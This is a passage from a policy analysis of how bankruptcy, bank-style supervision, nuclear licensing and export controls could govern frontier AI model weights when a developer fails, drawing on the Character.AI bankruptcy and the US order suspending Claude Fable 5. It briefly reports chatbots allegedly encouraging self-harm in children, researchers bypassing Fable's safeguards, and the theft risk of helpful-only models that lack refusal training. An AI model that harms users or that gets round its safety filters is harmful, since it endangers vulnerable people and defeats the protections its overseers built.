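The exception preserves regulators' existing powers but gives them no new ones, and few US laws deal with the security of model weights. California's SB 53 of 2025 probably comes closest. It requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework that covers how they protect unreleased weights. Each violation carries a fine of up to $1m, but that is a weak deterrent for a bankrupt company, because in Chapter 7 most fines for past conduct are paid only after ordinary creditors.

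### Midlantic and the right to walk away

Section 554 lets a trustee abandon property that is worth little or costs more than it brings in. The property usually goes back to the bankrupt company, which by then may have no staff or money.

The Supreme Court limited this power in *Midlantic National Bank v. New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection* (1986). Quanta Resources, a waste-oil processor, had gone bankrupt with about 470,000 gallons of toxic oil at sites in New York and New Jersey. Cleaning up the New York site would have cost more than the property was worth, so the trustee abandoned it, dismissed the 24-hour guards and shut off the fire-suppression system. New York then spent about $2.5m making the site safe. The Court held, by five votes to four, that a trustee may not abandon property in violation of a state law reasonably designed to protect public health or safety from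 identified hazards. It objected in particular to the trustee's removal of the guards and other security measures, which had made the danger worse.

A government lawyer trying to stop a trustee from abandoning model weights would rely on this case, but would need to point to a law that the abandonment would break. The Court also stressed that its rule was narrow and concerned imminent and identifiable harm. The danger from stolen weights is harder for a judge to see than the danger from leaking drums of oil, because it depends on who takes the weights, what the model can do and how much it adds to what free models can already do. Even in cases about chemicals, lower courts have disagreed about how serious the danger has to be.

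*Midlantic* also didn't provide any money. A trustee who may not abandon the weights but has nothing to spend can't hire guards. If the state steps in, it may recover some of its costs if the estate has anything left, because several appeals courts have ranked urgent cleanups among the costs of the bankruptcy, ahead of ordinary debts.

Unlike waste oil, weights are cheap to dispose of. A trustee with worthless but dangerous weights could delete every copy, leaving nothing to abandon. This requires staff who know where all the backups are, so the trustee should do it before they leave. A model that might still sell for a few million dollars is harder to deal with. Creditors could object to its deletion, but the estate might be unable to keep it safe until a buyer is found.

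### Who gets paid first: an invented example

A hypothetical developer owes $350m to a lender, with all its property, including the weights, as collateral. It owes another $1.8bn to unsecured creditors, who have no collateral. These include cloud providers whose contracts it broke, customers, and people its model has harmed. During the bankruptcy, guarding the weights costs $20m, and lawyers' and bankers' fees and other necessary expenses come to $40m. The company has no cash, so the money for these expenses and debts has to come from selling its property.

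| | Sale brings $500m | Sale brings $370m | Sale brings $300m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lender ($350m) | $350m | $350m | $300m |
| Guarding the weights ($20m) | $20m | $6.7m | nothing |
| Other case costs ($40m) | $40m | $13.3m | nothing |
| Unsecured creditors ($1.8bn) | $90m | nothing | nothing |

The lender comes first because the weights are its collateral. The cost of guarding them during the case should count as an administrative expense, a cost of preserving the estate, which ranks behind the lender's claim on its collateral but ahead of the unsecured creditors. In the middle column, $20m is left for $60m of such expenses, so each gets a third of what it needs. (The example leaves out smaller claims with special priority, such as recent wages and some taxes.)

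How much a security firm recovers depends largely on when it did the work. If it did the work before the bankruptcy filing and hasn't been paid, it is usually an unsecured creditor and would get five cents on the dollar in the best column. Security firms that understand this may stop work before the bankruptcy starts. After a sale, the buyer pays for security, but if the case closes and no one has bought the weights, no one is required to pay for it.

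The estate could fund security in two ways. Section 506(c) lets it charge a lender for the necessary costs of preserving the lender's collateral, and guarding a trade secret seems to fit that description well. But lenders who finance a Chapter 11 case often ask the company to give up this right. These lenders also often agree to set aside some money for lawyers and bankers, and a judge or a regulator could press them to do the same for security.

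### How Character.AI ended up in court

Character.AI is the nearest real case. Its app let people chat with invented characters, and the company was once worth more than $1bn. In August 2024 Google hired its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, along with some of their staff, and bought a non-exclusive license to its technology. The Wall Street Journal put the price at about $2.7bn. *What this bankruptcy says about AI startups* (McKim, 2026) describes the deal as an unusual way to acquire a company. Character.AI carried on, but it largely stopped training its own large models and built on other firms' open models.

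Families sued Character.AI, alleging that its chatbots had drawn children into sexual conversations and encouraged self-harm, and several states opened investigations or sued. The company settled some of the families' cases in 2026. On October 12 it filed for Chapter 11 in Delaware with assets and debts each estimated at $50m to $100m, according to a Reuters report carried by KSL, *Character.AI files for bankruptcy, agrees to sell some assets for $20 million*. Company lawyers blamed the bankruptcy on development costs, lawsuits and dealings with regulators.

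Character.ai still had $59.4m in the bank, according to court papers cited in *Character.ai loses 66 of its 86 staff to Disney* (Rijo, 2026). At its reported losses of $8m to $9m a month, that money would have lasted about seven months.

However, the company had lost most of its staff. Of the 86 employees it had at the end of September, 66 had accepted jobs at Disney by the day after the filing. Only 18 remained on the payroll, six of them on the safety team, while the app still had about 12 million users. The company expected eight employees to stay until the end of the case. It also asked to reject its New York office contract and abandon the furniture, an ordinary use of sections 365 and 554.

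Disney was also the "stalking horse", the opening bidder whose offer sets the minimum for an auction. It offered $20m for a perpetual, non-exclusive license to some of the technology and for certain legal claims. Park (2026), in *Disney Wants Character.AI's Tech Without Its Lawsuits*, relays a Wired report that Disney had asked the company to go bankrupt so that Disney could get the trust-and-safety technology and other intellectual property without the lawsuits. Bankruptcy makes this possible because section 363 allows a sale "free and clear" of many claims against the seller. People with claims over past harm then usually have to seek payment from the estate, not the buyer.

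Few other buyers were interested at first. *Character.ai drew one unusable offer from 28 potential buyers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company's banker blamed the lack of interest on the lawsuits and investigations. It also reports that Disney had already paid $7.5m before the auction. If another bidder had won, Disney would still have kept the staff it had hired and received a $700,000 fee, according to *Disney keeps Character.ai's ex-CEO and staff even if outbid, 8 states say* (Rijo, 2026).

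### The fight over the chats

The states intervened two days after the filing. Eventually 39 of them and the District of Columbia set nine conditions for any buyer of the platform and its users' data, and objected to the auction rules. At the end of October, Judge Brendan Shannon indicated that he would overrule the objections, and he approved the rules on November 4. The company's standard contract for bidders, filed the next day, offered the property "as is" and contained none of the nine conditions (Rijo 2026, *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*).

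On November 14 the company named an opening bidder for the app and everything else outside Disney's license. The bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, had been incorporated the day before. It offered $10m in cash and agreed to take on some debts. The company asked to keep the bidder's backer secret, arguing that publicity could reveal the backer's investment strategy (Hong, 2026, *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*). The judge made disclosure a condition of approving the bid, and the backer turned out to be Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*).

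By then 42 attorneys general had asked the court to reject the deal. The chats came from more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. The attorneys general argued that state law barred the sale of chats that users wrote as minors or that contained sensitive information. They also argued that the company could not transfer the platform without the safeguards that state consumer and chatbot laws require. Hong notes that the $10m agreement did not require the buyer to keep existing privacy protections and did not limit what it could do with the data later.

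The signed contract contained statements by Character.AI about user consent, age checks and minors, but these lapsed when the sale closed. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, found that the buyer made no promises about safety after the sale, and that the contract called for a court order imposing no obligations on the buyer beyond those it had accepted. If a buyer of frontier weights insisted on the same terms, a bankruptcy judge who added a security condition would risk losing the sale.

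Under the Bankruptcy Code, when a company wants to sell personal data contrary to its own privacy policy, a consumer privacy ombudsman reviews the sale and advises the judge. The US Trustee appointed Lucy Thomson as ombudsman on November 18, nineteen days before the eventual hearing date. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026), relying on a statement by North Carolina's attorney general, reports that her review also covers AI-related assets and the running of the platform.

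### The December auction

The company held its auction on December 1, fifty days after filing, and announced the results the next day in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Smirks and Pangs won the app, the brand and the AI models with a bid of more than $32m. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports that the cash part was $24.7m, nearly two and a half times the bidder's opening offer. Disney won its license for $20m. If Smirks and Pangs fails to complete the purchase, Immersive Holdings can take its place.

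The court had not approved either sale by early December. It scheduled a hearing for December 7 and 8, and the company hoped to close both deals around the end of the month.

Under the announced terms, the buyer will not receive under-18s' accounts or data, but it will receive adults' chats so that they can keep using their accounts. The attorneys general had asked the court to exclude children's conversations at a minimum, so their pressure probably had some effect even though the judge had overruled their first objections. The company also announced that Smirks and Pangs is "committed to maintaining" its safety and privacy standards. A commitment in a press release is much weaker than one in a court order, and states worry that a new owner could reverse the limits that Character.AI voluntarily placed on minors.

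### Did anyone deal with the weights or the safeguards?

Smirks and Pangs is buying the models as part of a package. *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Disney's license covers training and safety code but no finished models. Disney will therefore have the safety code without the models, and Smirks and Pangs may have the models without the safety code, depending on what it receives with the platform. Most of the people who built both now work for Disney.

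In a November filing, the states did ask the judge to exclude models trained on certain sensitive data from the sale, but their concern was privacy. Jones (2026) supports them in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, arguing that a model can retain personal details from a child's chats even after the chats are deleted. Character.AI has acknowledged using conversations to train its models, so leaving minors' accounts out of the sale solves only part of the privacy problem.

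The states also cited cases in which the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, ordered companies to destroy models. In 2022 it made WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, destroy models built with data from children under 13 in its Kurbo weight-loss program. It had earlier made the photo company Everalbum destroy models built with users' biometric data. These orders show that a US regulator can already force a company to delete a model, but their legal basis was how the companies had obtained the data. An agency that wanted a model deleted because it could help someone build a weapon would need a different legal basis.

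Nobody appears to have disputed how to protect the weights from theft, and there was little reason to, because a thief who wanted a model like Character.AI's could download for free one of the open models it was built on. The case therefore can't show how a bankruptcy court would handle weights whose theft would endanger the public. It is better evidence about the surrounding conditions, such as how quickly the staff left and how little time outsiders had to check a buyer they had never heard of.

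It may even overstate how much money would be available. The cash in the bank and the cash bids total about $104m before the costs of the case, or less if Disney's earlier payment counts toward its price, while debts are estimated at no more than $100m. An estate in that position can pay six safety employees for a few months, but a frontier developer that filed only after using up its cash might not be able to.

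### 23andMe

The genetic-testing company 23andMe filed for Chapter 11 in March 2025 with data on about 15 million customers. More than two dozen states sued to stop it from selling DNA data without each customer's consent, and an ombudsman reviewed the sale. In June 2025 the judge approved a $305m sale to TTAM Research Institute, a nonprofit led by 23andMe co-founder Anne Wojcicki, which had outbid the drug company Regeneron. TTAM agreed to keep the existing privacy policies, let customers delete their data, and set up a privacy advisory board.

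In both cases state officials won concessions from a buyer without stopping the sale. 23andMe's customers knew who wanted their data and could ask the company to delete it before the sale closed, and nearly two million reportedly did. The people at risk from a stolen AI model have no comparable way to protect themselves, since they may never have been customers.

### Exceptions Congress has already made

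The ombudsman in both cases comes from a privacy procedure that Congress added to the Code in 2005. Congress was responding to the bankrupt toy retailer Toysmart, which tried in 2000 to sell customer data that it had promised never to share.

Bankruptcy law has special rules for some businesses whose closure could hurt people who are not creditors. When a hospital goes bankrupt, the court normally orders the appointment of an ombudsman to monitor patient care, and a trustee who closes the hospital must make reasonable efforts to move patients somewhere suitable. In a railroad bankruptcy, the judge and the trustee must consider the public interest as well as the interests of creditors and shareholders.

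No such exception covers dangerous technology. By analogy, Congress could require an independent security expert in any bankruptcy that involves frontier weights, tell judges to weigh public safety when they choose between bids, and require that the people guarding the weights be paid before the lenders. This is an inference from the existing exceptions, not a published proposal. The last change would probably meet the most resistance, because lenders would charge developers more for credit if someone else could be paid first from their collateral. It also wouldn't help an estate with no assets, which would need outside money.

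## When should a supervisor step in, and what happens to a solvent developer that loses its license?

Character.AI still had about seven months of cash when it filed for bankruptcy, but most of its employees had already accepted jobs at Disney. A supervisor (a public authority with continuing powers to inspect a licensed firm and give it orders) would have had to step in well before the filing to keep the safety team together. Stepping in early is more likely to leave enough money and people for a safe closure, but it may close a company that one more funding round would have saved.

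Suppose a developer has $600m and spends $100m a month more than it takes in, and a careful closure would cost $150m. After five months it has $100m left, so a supervisor who acts then is $50m short. Closing the company after two months would leave plenty of money, but investors might have rescued it in the third. One solution is to make the company set aside the $150m at the start. It then has four and a half months to find investors instead of six, and the supervisor can wait that long and still pay for a safe closure, although the reserve doesn't stop the engineers from leaving.

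No country appears to license frontier developers, so the points below about AI are inferences from other industries unless they come from a named proposal.

### Fixed triggers in bank law

In the 1980s, US supervisors let many insolvent savings institutions stay open in the hope that they would recover. The eventual cleanup cost taxpayers more than $100bn. Congress responded in 1991 with prompt corrective action, a set of rules that ties the supervisor's response to a bank's capital, the cushion of shareholders' money that absorbs losses first. The law uses several capital ratios, and a bank's worst ratio decides its category. The simplest one compares core capital with total assets:

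| Capital as a share of assets | Category | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 5% or more | well capitalized | none |
| 4% to 5% | adequately capitalized | limits on deposits raised through brokers |
| below 4% | undercapitalized | the bank must submit a plan to rebuild its capital, and may grow only within limits |
| below 3% | significantly undercapitalized | the supervisor must go further, for example by ordering a share sale, a merger or a change of managers |
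| 2% or less (on a slightly different measure) | critically undercapitalized | a receiver or conservator takes over, normally within 90 days |

In the last case, the supervisor can choose another course only if the FDIC agrees and the supervisor records why it would work better. Fixed triggers like these help a supervisor resist managers who plead for more time, and a supervisor about to close a trillion-dollar AI company would need that help even more.

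But a trigger can fail if the measure it relies on is late or incomplete. Capital often falls late, after a bank has made its bad loans. The Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, concluded in 2011 that prompt corrective action had not prevented widespread losses to the Deposit Insurance Fund. Silicon Valley Bank still counted as well capitalized in the week it failed, because its capital ratios left out most of the losses on its bonds.

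### Four candidate triggers for an AI developer

The closest counterpart to a capital ratio is the number of months until the cash runs out. This is easy to calculate, but it is hard to choose the level that should trigger intervention. A six-month trigger would not have flagged Character.AI before it filed. A twelve-month trigger would require OpenAI to start 2027 with about $40bn, the amount it expects to use up that year, and many healthy startups would fail the same test shortly before each funding round. The measure is meaningless for Anthropic, because it took in more cash than it spent in the first half of 2026. A supervisor would also have to compare the company's liquid funds with the payments it has promised for the coming year. After its share sale, Anthropic had about three times what it needed.

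A missed payment to a cloud provider is easier to verify, because the provider can report it too. But it comes late, since a company short of cash will put off other bills before it risks losing its servers. The provider may also be an investor and quietly agree to wait. A duty to report any request for more time would give the supervisor an earlier warning.

Losing security staff threatens the model weights most directly, and it can happen while the company still has money. Keeping one person on duty around the clock takes at least five employees, because a week has 168 hours and each of them works about 40. The six safety employees left at Character.AI could barely have filled one such post. A supervisor could therefore step in when the number of qualified staff falls below a set minimum. It would have to act within days, given how quickly hundreds of OpenAI employees threatened to leave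 in 2023. News of the intervention might lead more people to leave. US bank supervisors keep their ratings of individual banks confidential, but an AI developer with public shareholders might have to disclose an intervention.

After a serious breach, such as the theft of a model, it would make more sense for a supervisor to inspect the company and order it to fix the weakness than to close it. Well-funded companies suffer breaches too, and closure would disperse the people best placed to find out how the breach happened.

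None of these signs is reliable enough to justify closure by itself, but each could justify a milder step, as in bank law. A developer with less than a year's cash might have to report monthly and set aside money for closing down. One without enough security staff might have to accept outside specialists and get permission before transferring any weights. The supervisor would appoint a receiver only once the developer could no longer pay for security or refused to follow orders.

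### Mehta's numerical buffers

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) contains the nearest published proposal to a capital ratio for AI. It adapts Basel III, the international standards for bank capital, to the AI systems that developers use internally. A developer with a riskier system would have to provide a larger safety buffer of money, time and independent audits, and would face tighter controls, such as isolating the system from networks or slowing its deployment. The scheme would start as a voluntary pilot, and Mehta acknowledges that the US agencies it relies on can't currently force developers to report.

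Three scores determine the buffer:

- **Effective Compute-at-Risk** estimates how much damage a misaligned model could do. It multiplies the computing power used in training by the model's autonomy and its reach. Autonomy and reach each run from 0 to 1, relative to the most autonomous and most widely deployed systems in the industry.
- **Cumulative Red-Team Hours** counts the hours that experts have spent attacking the model to find weaknesses. An hour counts for more if the tester is independent and has good access. With full access to the weights it counts in full, and with only ordinary outside access it counts as a fifth of an hour. Mehta calls these access weights placeholders.
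- **The Alignment Robustness Score** runs from 0 to 1 and measures how consistently the model behaves safely under hostile prompts and on long tasks.

These scores would be bad triggers for resolution because they describe the model, and a company can collapse while its model stays the same. If the whole security team resigned, the robustness score would not change, and the red-team hours would not fall because they are a running total.

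Effective Compute-at-Risk could even move in the wrong direction when a developer loses its license. Suppose a model has an autonomy score of 0.8 and a reach of 0.5, so its Effective Compute-at-Risk is 0.4 times its training compute. The developer then takes the model offline, and its reach falls to 0.05. Effective Compute-at-Risk drops by 90%, although the weights are as useful to a thief as before. Mehta anticipates part of this problem and sets a minimum reach for the most capable models, so that an isolated model doesn't count as harmless. But a small minimum would still allow a large drop.

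Other parts of the proposal would be more useful. A supervisor could use training compute and autonomy, leaving out reach, to help decide which developers need early intervention. Mehta would also put stricter requirements on "systemically important" developers, whose failure or compromise would affect the whole industry. The buffers would normally follow recent trends, but a dangerous test result could tighten them immediately. A supervisor could treat money and staff the same way, with regular cash reports and an immediate response if key people leave.

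Mehta's counterpart to a bank's living will is a plan for interrupting or retiring a dangerous model, but a company in financial trouble would need a broader plan. Mehta also concedes that AI has no equivalent of a balance sheet for auditors to check, and no central bank that can repair the damage if the buffers fail.

### A revoked license leaves the weights behind

A developer that loses its license may no longer train or offer models, but the weights are still on its servers. It also loses revenue while its bills continue. Even Anthropic has promised to spend far more in later years than it holds today. A solvent developer that lost its license could therefore go bankrupt unless its suppliers released it from its contracts.

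US nuclear law separates permission to operate a reactor from permission to possess it. When a power plant closes for good, its owner certifies to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) that it has stopped the reactor and removed the fuel. Once the NRC has recorded both certifications, the owner may no longer run the reactor or put fuel back in it. But the license remains in force, even past its expiry date, until the NRC ends it in writing. Until then, the owner may possess the plant and must keep the spent fuel safe and guarded. The industry has traditionally called a license at this stage a possession-only license.

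The owner also needs the NRC's consent to transfer the license. If a bankruptcy petition is filed by or against the owner, its parent or an affiliate, the owner must immediately notify the NRC in writing, naming the court and the date. The NRC imposes a similar duty on companies that hold smaller amounts of radioactive material. Copying this rule for AI would impose little burden, and it would at least bring a security expert into the case early. But the notice comes only after the filing, which may be too late to keep the staff.

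The owner of a nuclear reactor must keep guarding the fuel even after going bankrupt, but this is easier if the owner still has income. The Californian utility PG&E went bankrupt in 2001 and again in 2019, while it was responsible for the Humboldt Bay reactor, which had been shut since 1976. PG&E still had millions of electricity customers paying their bills. An AI developer barred from selling its models would have no such income.

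A developer that loses its license for misconduct may be the wrong party to guard its model weights. Under section 186 of the Atomic Energy Act, the NRC can retake possession of nuclear material as soon as it revokes a license. In cases of extreme importance to security or public safety, it can retake the material before the usual legal procedures, or enter and operate the facility, paying compensation for its use. By analogy, an AI law would need to provide a possession license for developers that close responsibly and let the regulator take the weights from those that don't.

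Possession of model weights is harder to supervise than possession of nuclear fuel, because inspectors can count fuel rods but can't prove that nobody kept a copy of a model. A former developer with enough chips could also go on using its model privately, while a closed reactor can't produce power in secret. A possession license would therefore have to limit the computing power connected to the weights, or require the owner to keep them offline or delete them.

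### What would supervision proposals allow?

Wills's *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers* is the most developed argument for modeling AI supervision on bank supervision. He proposes a law that would forbid developers from certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless they submit to supervision. Supervisors could read internal documents, interview employees and observe meetings. They could start with informal advice, then require changes or delay a product, and in extreme cases revoke a license.

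Access to the company would help a supervisor notice that security staff were unhappy before they resigned. Wills wants supervisors to have wide discretion because AI changes quickly, but Congress limited bank supervisors' discretion in 1991 because they had used it to postpone hard decisions. Fixed triggers could require a supervisor to step in when a developer runs out of cash or key staff, while leaving the supervisor discretion over questions about the model itself.

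If the law covered only training and deployment, a developer that had stopped both might no longer be supervised, even though it still held the weights. To prevent this, the law would also have to cover holding the weights of a sufficiently capable model.

Anthropic's June 2026 proposal would let the US government block or delay deployments that pose catastrophic risks. According to Quartz (2026), it would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, from companies with over $500m in AI revenue or over $1bn in AI research spending. A developer that is closing down could soon fall below both financial thresholds, so a law built on this proposal should keep it covered until it has deleted or handed over its weights. The proposal does cover security during normal operation, and Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes weights as valuable targets for attackers,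 including well-resourced states.

In November, Anthropic's chief executive went further, calling for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and government power to block risky training (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*).

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who was about to join OpenAI, prefers private auditors licensed by the government. In *What Should Be Done*, he suggests that developers might need the auditors' certification to operate, or that certified developers could get benefits such as protection from some lawsuits. He expects uncertified developers to struggle to find insurance and large corporate customers. That would make the threat of losing certification effective, but losing it could start the financial collapse that resolution is supposed to manage.

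All these powers mainly serve to stop a developer from doing something dangerous. After revoking a license, a supervisor also has to make the company keep guarding the weights, and needs money and staff in case the company can't.

### How the US government switched off Fable

The real case closest to a revoked license lasted less than three weeks. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public, with strong filters against its use in hacking. It also gave Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted organizations for cyber defense.

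At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Because the order took effect immediately and the company could not reliably check users' nationality, it shut off both models for everyone within hours but kept its older models available.

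The government relied on export control law. The Commerce Department can send a company an "is informed" letter, which tells it privately that it now needs a license to export a particular item. The department does not have to consult the public. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, notes that the government had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but had never before enforced export controls against access to an AI model. According to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said he feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or elsewhere could deploy the models.

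The order's legal basis was doubtful. Commerce cited a rule about military intelligence users from certain countries, yet restricted foreign nationals from everywhere. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* also questions whether answering a prompt exports anything, because the user never sees the model's weights or code. Export rules have traditionally treated cloud computing as a service they don't cover. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers thought existing law did not cover it. Export law fits weights much better, so a similar order against sending them abroad would probably have a stronger legal basis.

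The two sides also disagree about how much warning Anthropic had. Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. According to David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and it refused. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) quotes a senior official who blamed the company's reaction to the concerns. Anthropic replied that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness. It later found that every other model it tested, including older and weaker ones, could produce the same attack demonstration.

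Four members of Congress (2026), two from each party, asked Lutnick when officials first raised the problem and whether Anthropic had a chance to fix it. They also asked what it would take to restore access, and who would decide.

Access returned in stages after daily talks. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that on June 26 Lutnick allowed approved organizations and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos again, but reserved the right to change the terms. He lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and the public could use Fable again the next day, 19 days after the shutdown. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, help develop standards and report malicious activity to the government, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026). Anthropic's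 *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that a new filter blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but rejected harmless requests more often.

Anthropic survived easily because it could keep selling its other models, and its revenue rose strongly in the following quarter. A developer with a single product might not have lasted as long. The order also shows how a hasty withdrawal could weaken security. Rozenshtein warned that shutting out foreign employees might exclude researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government. They regained access to Mythos only after two weeks. An order revoking a license should exempt security staff from the start and state how the company can regain its license.

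### Closing by choice

Some AI safety advocates want a leading developer to close voluntarily and announce that it can't make its technology safe. A company that gave up hundreds of billions of dollars would be hard to dismiss as seeking publicity, and governments might take the danger more seriously. Rivals that say they would slow down if others did would have less excuse not to. Under a less drastic proposal, the developer would stop building stronger models and spend its remaining money on safety research and international coordination.

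The usual objection is that competitors would gain what the developer gave up. Its engineers could join rivals and take their knowledge with them, its customers would move to other models, and cloud providers could rent the freed computing power to a less careful competitor. The developer would also lose its influence over the industry, and a skeptical public might conclude that it had simply run out of money.

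A government that depended on the models might not let them disappear. The Atomic Energy Act allows the NRC to take over and operate a nuclear plant after revoking its license if the public needs the plant. No such law exists for AI, but the US government can generally take private property for public use if it pays compensation. The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can count as property. Congress would probably still have to authorize seizing a model. A solvent developer could prevent the seizure by deleting the weights first, unless a lender held them as collateral or a court had ordered their preservation.

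These objections are strong against the hope that closing one developer would stop the race, but weaker against closing it to protect a particular model. If the owners delete every copy, nobody can steal that model later. If they want to keep it for research, they need someone to guard it after the company is gone. Delaware law normally keeps a dissolved corporation in existence for only three years to settle its affairs.

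## Who would hold the model weights and keep the safeguards running?

No law in force names a custodian to hold a developer's model weights securely once the developer no longer can. In a US bankruptcy, the job would fall to whoever ran the estate. After a voluntary closure, it would fall to the former owners for as long as they kept paying for it. The nearest thing to a rule is in the European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which companies offering general-purpose AI can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories promise to protect a model until its weights are public or securely deleted. Running out of money doesn't end that duty, but the Code doesn't name anyone to take over if a signatory ceases to exist.

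No published proposal appears to settle who should hold a failed frontier developer's weights. The comparison of custodians and the escrow design below are therefore inferences from the Code, computer security and bankruptcy law.

### What there is to hold

Lawyers who write about AI bankruptcies list the assets that a buyer might want. Chafetz, Mushahwar and colleagues include stored datasets, labeled data and the interfaces through which customers reach a model, along with the weights. A custodian needs a list that also covers what a thief might want:

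| Item | Danger if stolen | Use to a custodian or successor |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of released models | a thief can run them without the filters | keeping the service going |
| Weights of unreleased models | may be more capable than anything on sale | sale or research |
| Training checkpoints (copies saved during training) | early ones have had no refusal training | tracing when a behavior first appeared |
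| Versions without safety training | answer dangerous requests immediately | testing what the model can do |
| Safety test results | may reveal which attacks work | judging how dangerous the model is |
| Training code | helps a rival build a similar model | repairing or retraining the model |
| Logs | may contain customers' conversations | finding out who copied what |
| Encryption keys and passwords | open everything else | without them, nobody can read the encrypted weights |

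Versions without safety training are easy to overlook, and they exist partly because of safety testing. Signatories to the Code commit to giving their testers the version with the fewest safeguards, such as a "helpful-only" model that has not learned to refuse, if one exists. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which compares the policies of twelve companies, quotes a similar rule at OpenAI. This makes sense because a thief could train the refusals out of the ordinary version, so testing that version would understate the danger. However, stealing the helpful-only version would save the thief that work.

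### Where the copies are

A frontier developer rarely keeps its weights in one building. It trains its models on rented servers and often sells access through cloud companies, which run the models in their own data centers. Some government customers run models on isolated networks for classified work, which a bankruptcy trustee can't readily access. There are also backups, and copies that researchers made for experiments and forgot about.

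A custodian has to find every copy of the weights because a thief needs only one. Suppose a developer has twenty copies, and each has an independent 1% chance of being stolen per year. The chance of losing at least one is then about 18% a year, compared with 2% if there were only two copies. Real risks are not independent, because several sites may share the same software flaw. A copy that the custodian doesn't know about is riskier than average, since nobody is updating the machine that stores it.

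The Code calls for a secure registry of every device and location where a signatory stores unpublished weights, and for alerts when someone copies weights to a device outside the company's control. With an up-to-date registry, a custodian could start work on the first day instead of tracking down laid-off engineers. But the registry lists only copies the company knew about, so cloud hosts and other partners would still have to confirm what they hold.

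### How much security is enough?

A 2024 report by the research organization RAND defines five security levels, which are the usual measure of how well a developer protects its model weights. Level 1 should stop amateurs, level 3 should stop criminal syndicates and disloyal insiders, and level 5 should stop the most important operations of the most capable states. Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, summarizes it in *Securing AI Model Weights*, which counts 38 distinct ways to attack a developer's weights.

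Developers' targets are often well below level 5. According to METR, Google DeepMind recommends level 2 for a model that gives modestly funded groups significant help with weapons of mass destruction. The company recommends level 4 for a model that could fully automate the work of its research teams, and adds that the whole industry would have to adopt that level together.

Level 5 security is still a goal, and a trustee who needed it next week could not buy it. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), published in May, is the first version of a standard for it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes a wider project with more than 50 participants from AI labs, chip providers, data centers and national security. The project covers threats from insiders and suppliers as well as hacking and break-ins. An essay published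 by the US think tank IFP calls for a national sprint to reach level 5.

The Code gives a more practical minimum for a custodian:

- encrypt the stored weights, and keep the keys in a tamper-resistant chip
- decrypt weights only when needed, into memory that loses its contents when the power goes off
- let only essential staff into the building, and inspect it for intruders and unknown devices
- check the background of anyone who might get access
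- pay a security team to watch for alerts and respond to them

The Code's standard outside attacker is a group of about ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1m to spend. The weights of a failed frontier developer would probably attract stronger attackers.

Weights are easier to protect in storage than in use, though. Thiergart and colleagues want a standard that still lets researchers work productively, which means many people and machines need fast access to the weights. A custodian that only stores them can disconnect its machines from every network, which removes many of the ways an attacker could reach them. It can't keep them all disconnected if it also has to run the model for customers.

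Custody need not last forever either. The Code exempts a model from its security rules once a more capable model can be freely downloaded. A custodian could use the same test to decide when to stop paying for security. It should check dangerous skills separately, because a model can fall behind overall and still be unusually good at hacking.

### Six possible custodians

| Candidate | Security | Skill with AI models | Conflict of interest | Legal power |
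|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bankruptcy trustee | has to hire it | very little | must raise money for creditors | strong over the company's property, under a court |
| Cloud host | strong, and often holds a copy already | good | often a creditor, an investor and a competitor | what its contract gives it |
| Another frontier developer | strong | the best available | could learn from a rival's weights | needs a contract or court order |
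| Government body | strong at intelligence agencies, uneven elsewhere | limited | may want to use the model itself | potentially the widest, if lawmakers grant it |
| Escrow agent | good for storage | usually little | small, since it works for a fee | what its contract gives it |
| Nonprofit | depends on its funding | depends on whom it can hire | small, unless the industry funds it | could own the weights outright |

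For the first few days, the cloud host is probably the best choice. It already has the weights and a security team on duty, and leaving the weights in place avoids a risky transfer. Over months, the host's conflicts of interest matter more. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all build their own models, and a host with unpaid bills may be one of the largest creditors. A contract could forbid the host from running or studying the weights, but outsiders would struggle to check whether it complied, because the host controls the machines.

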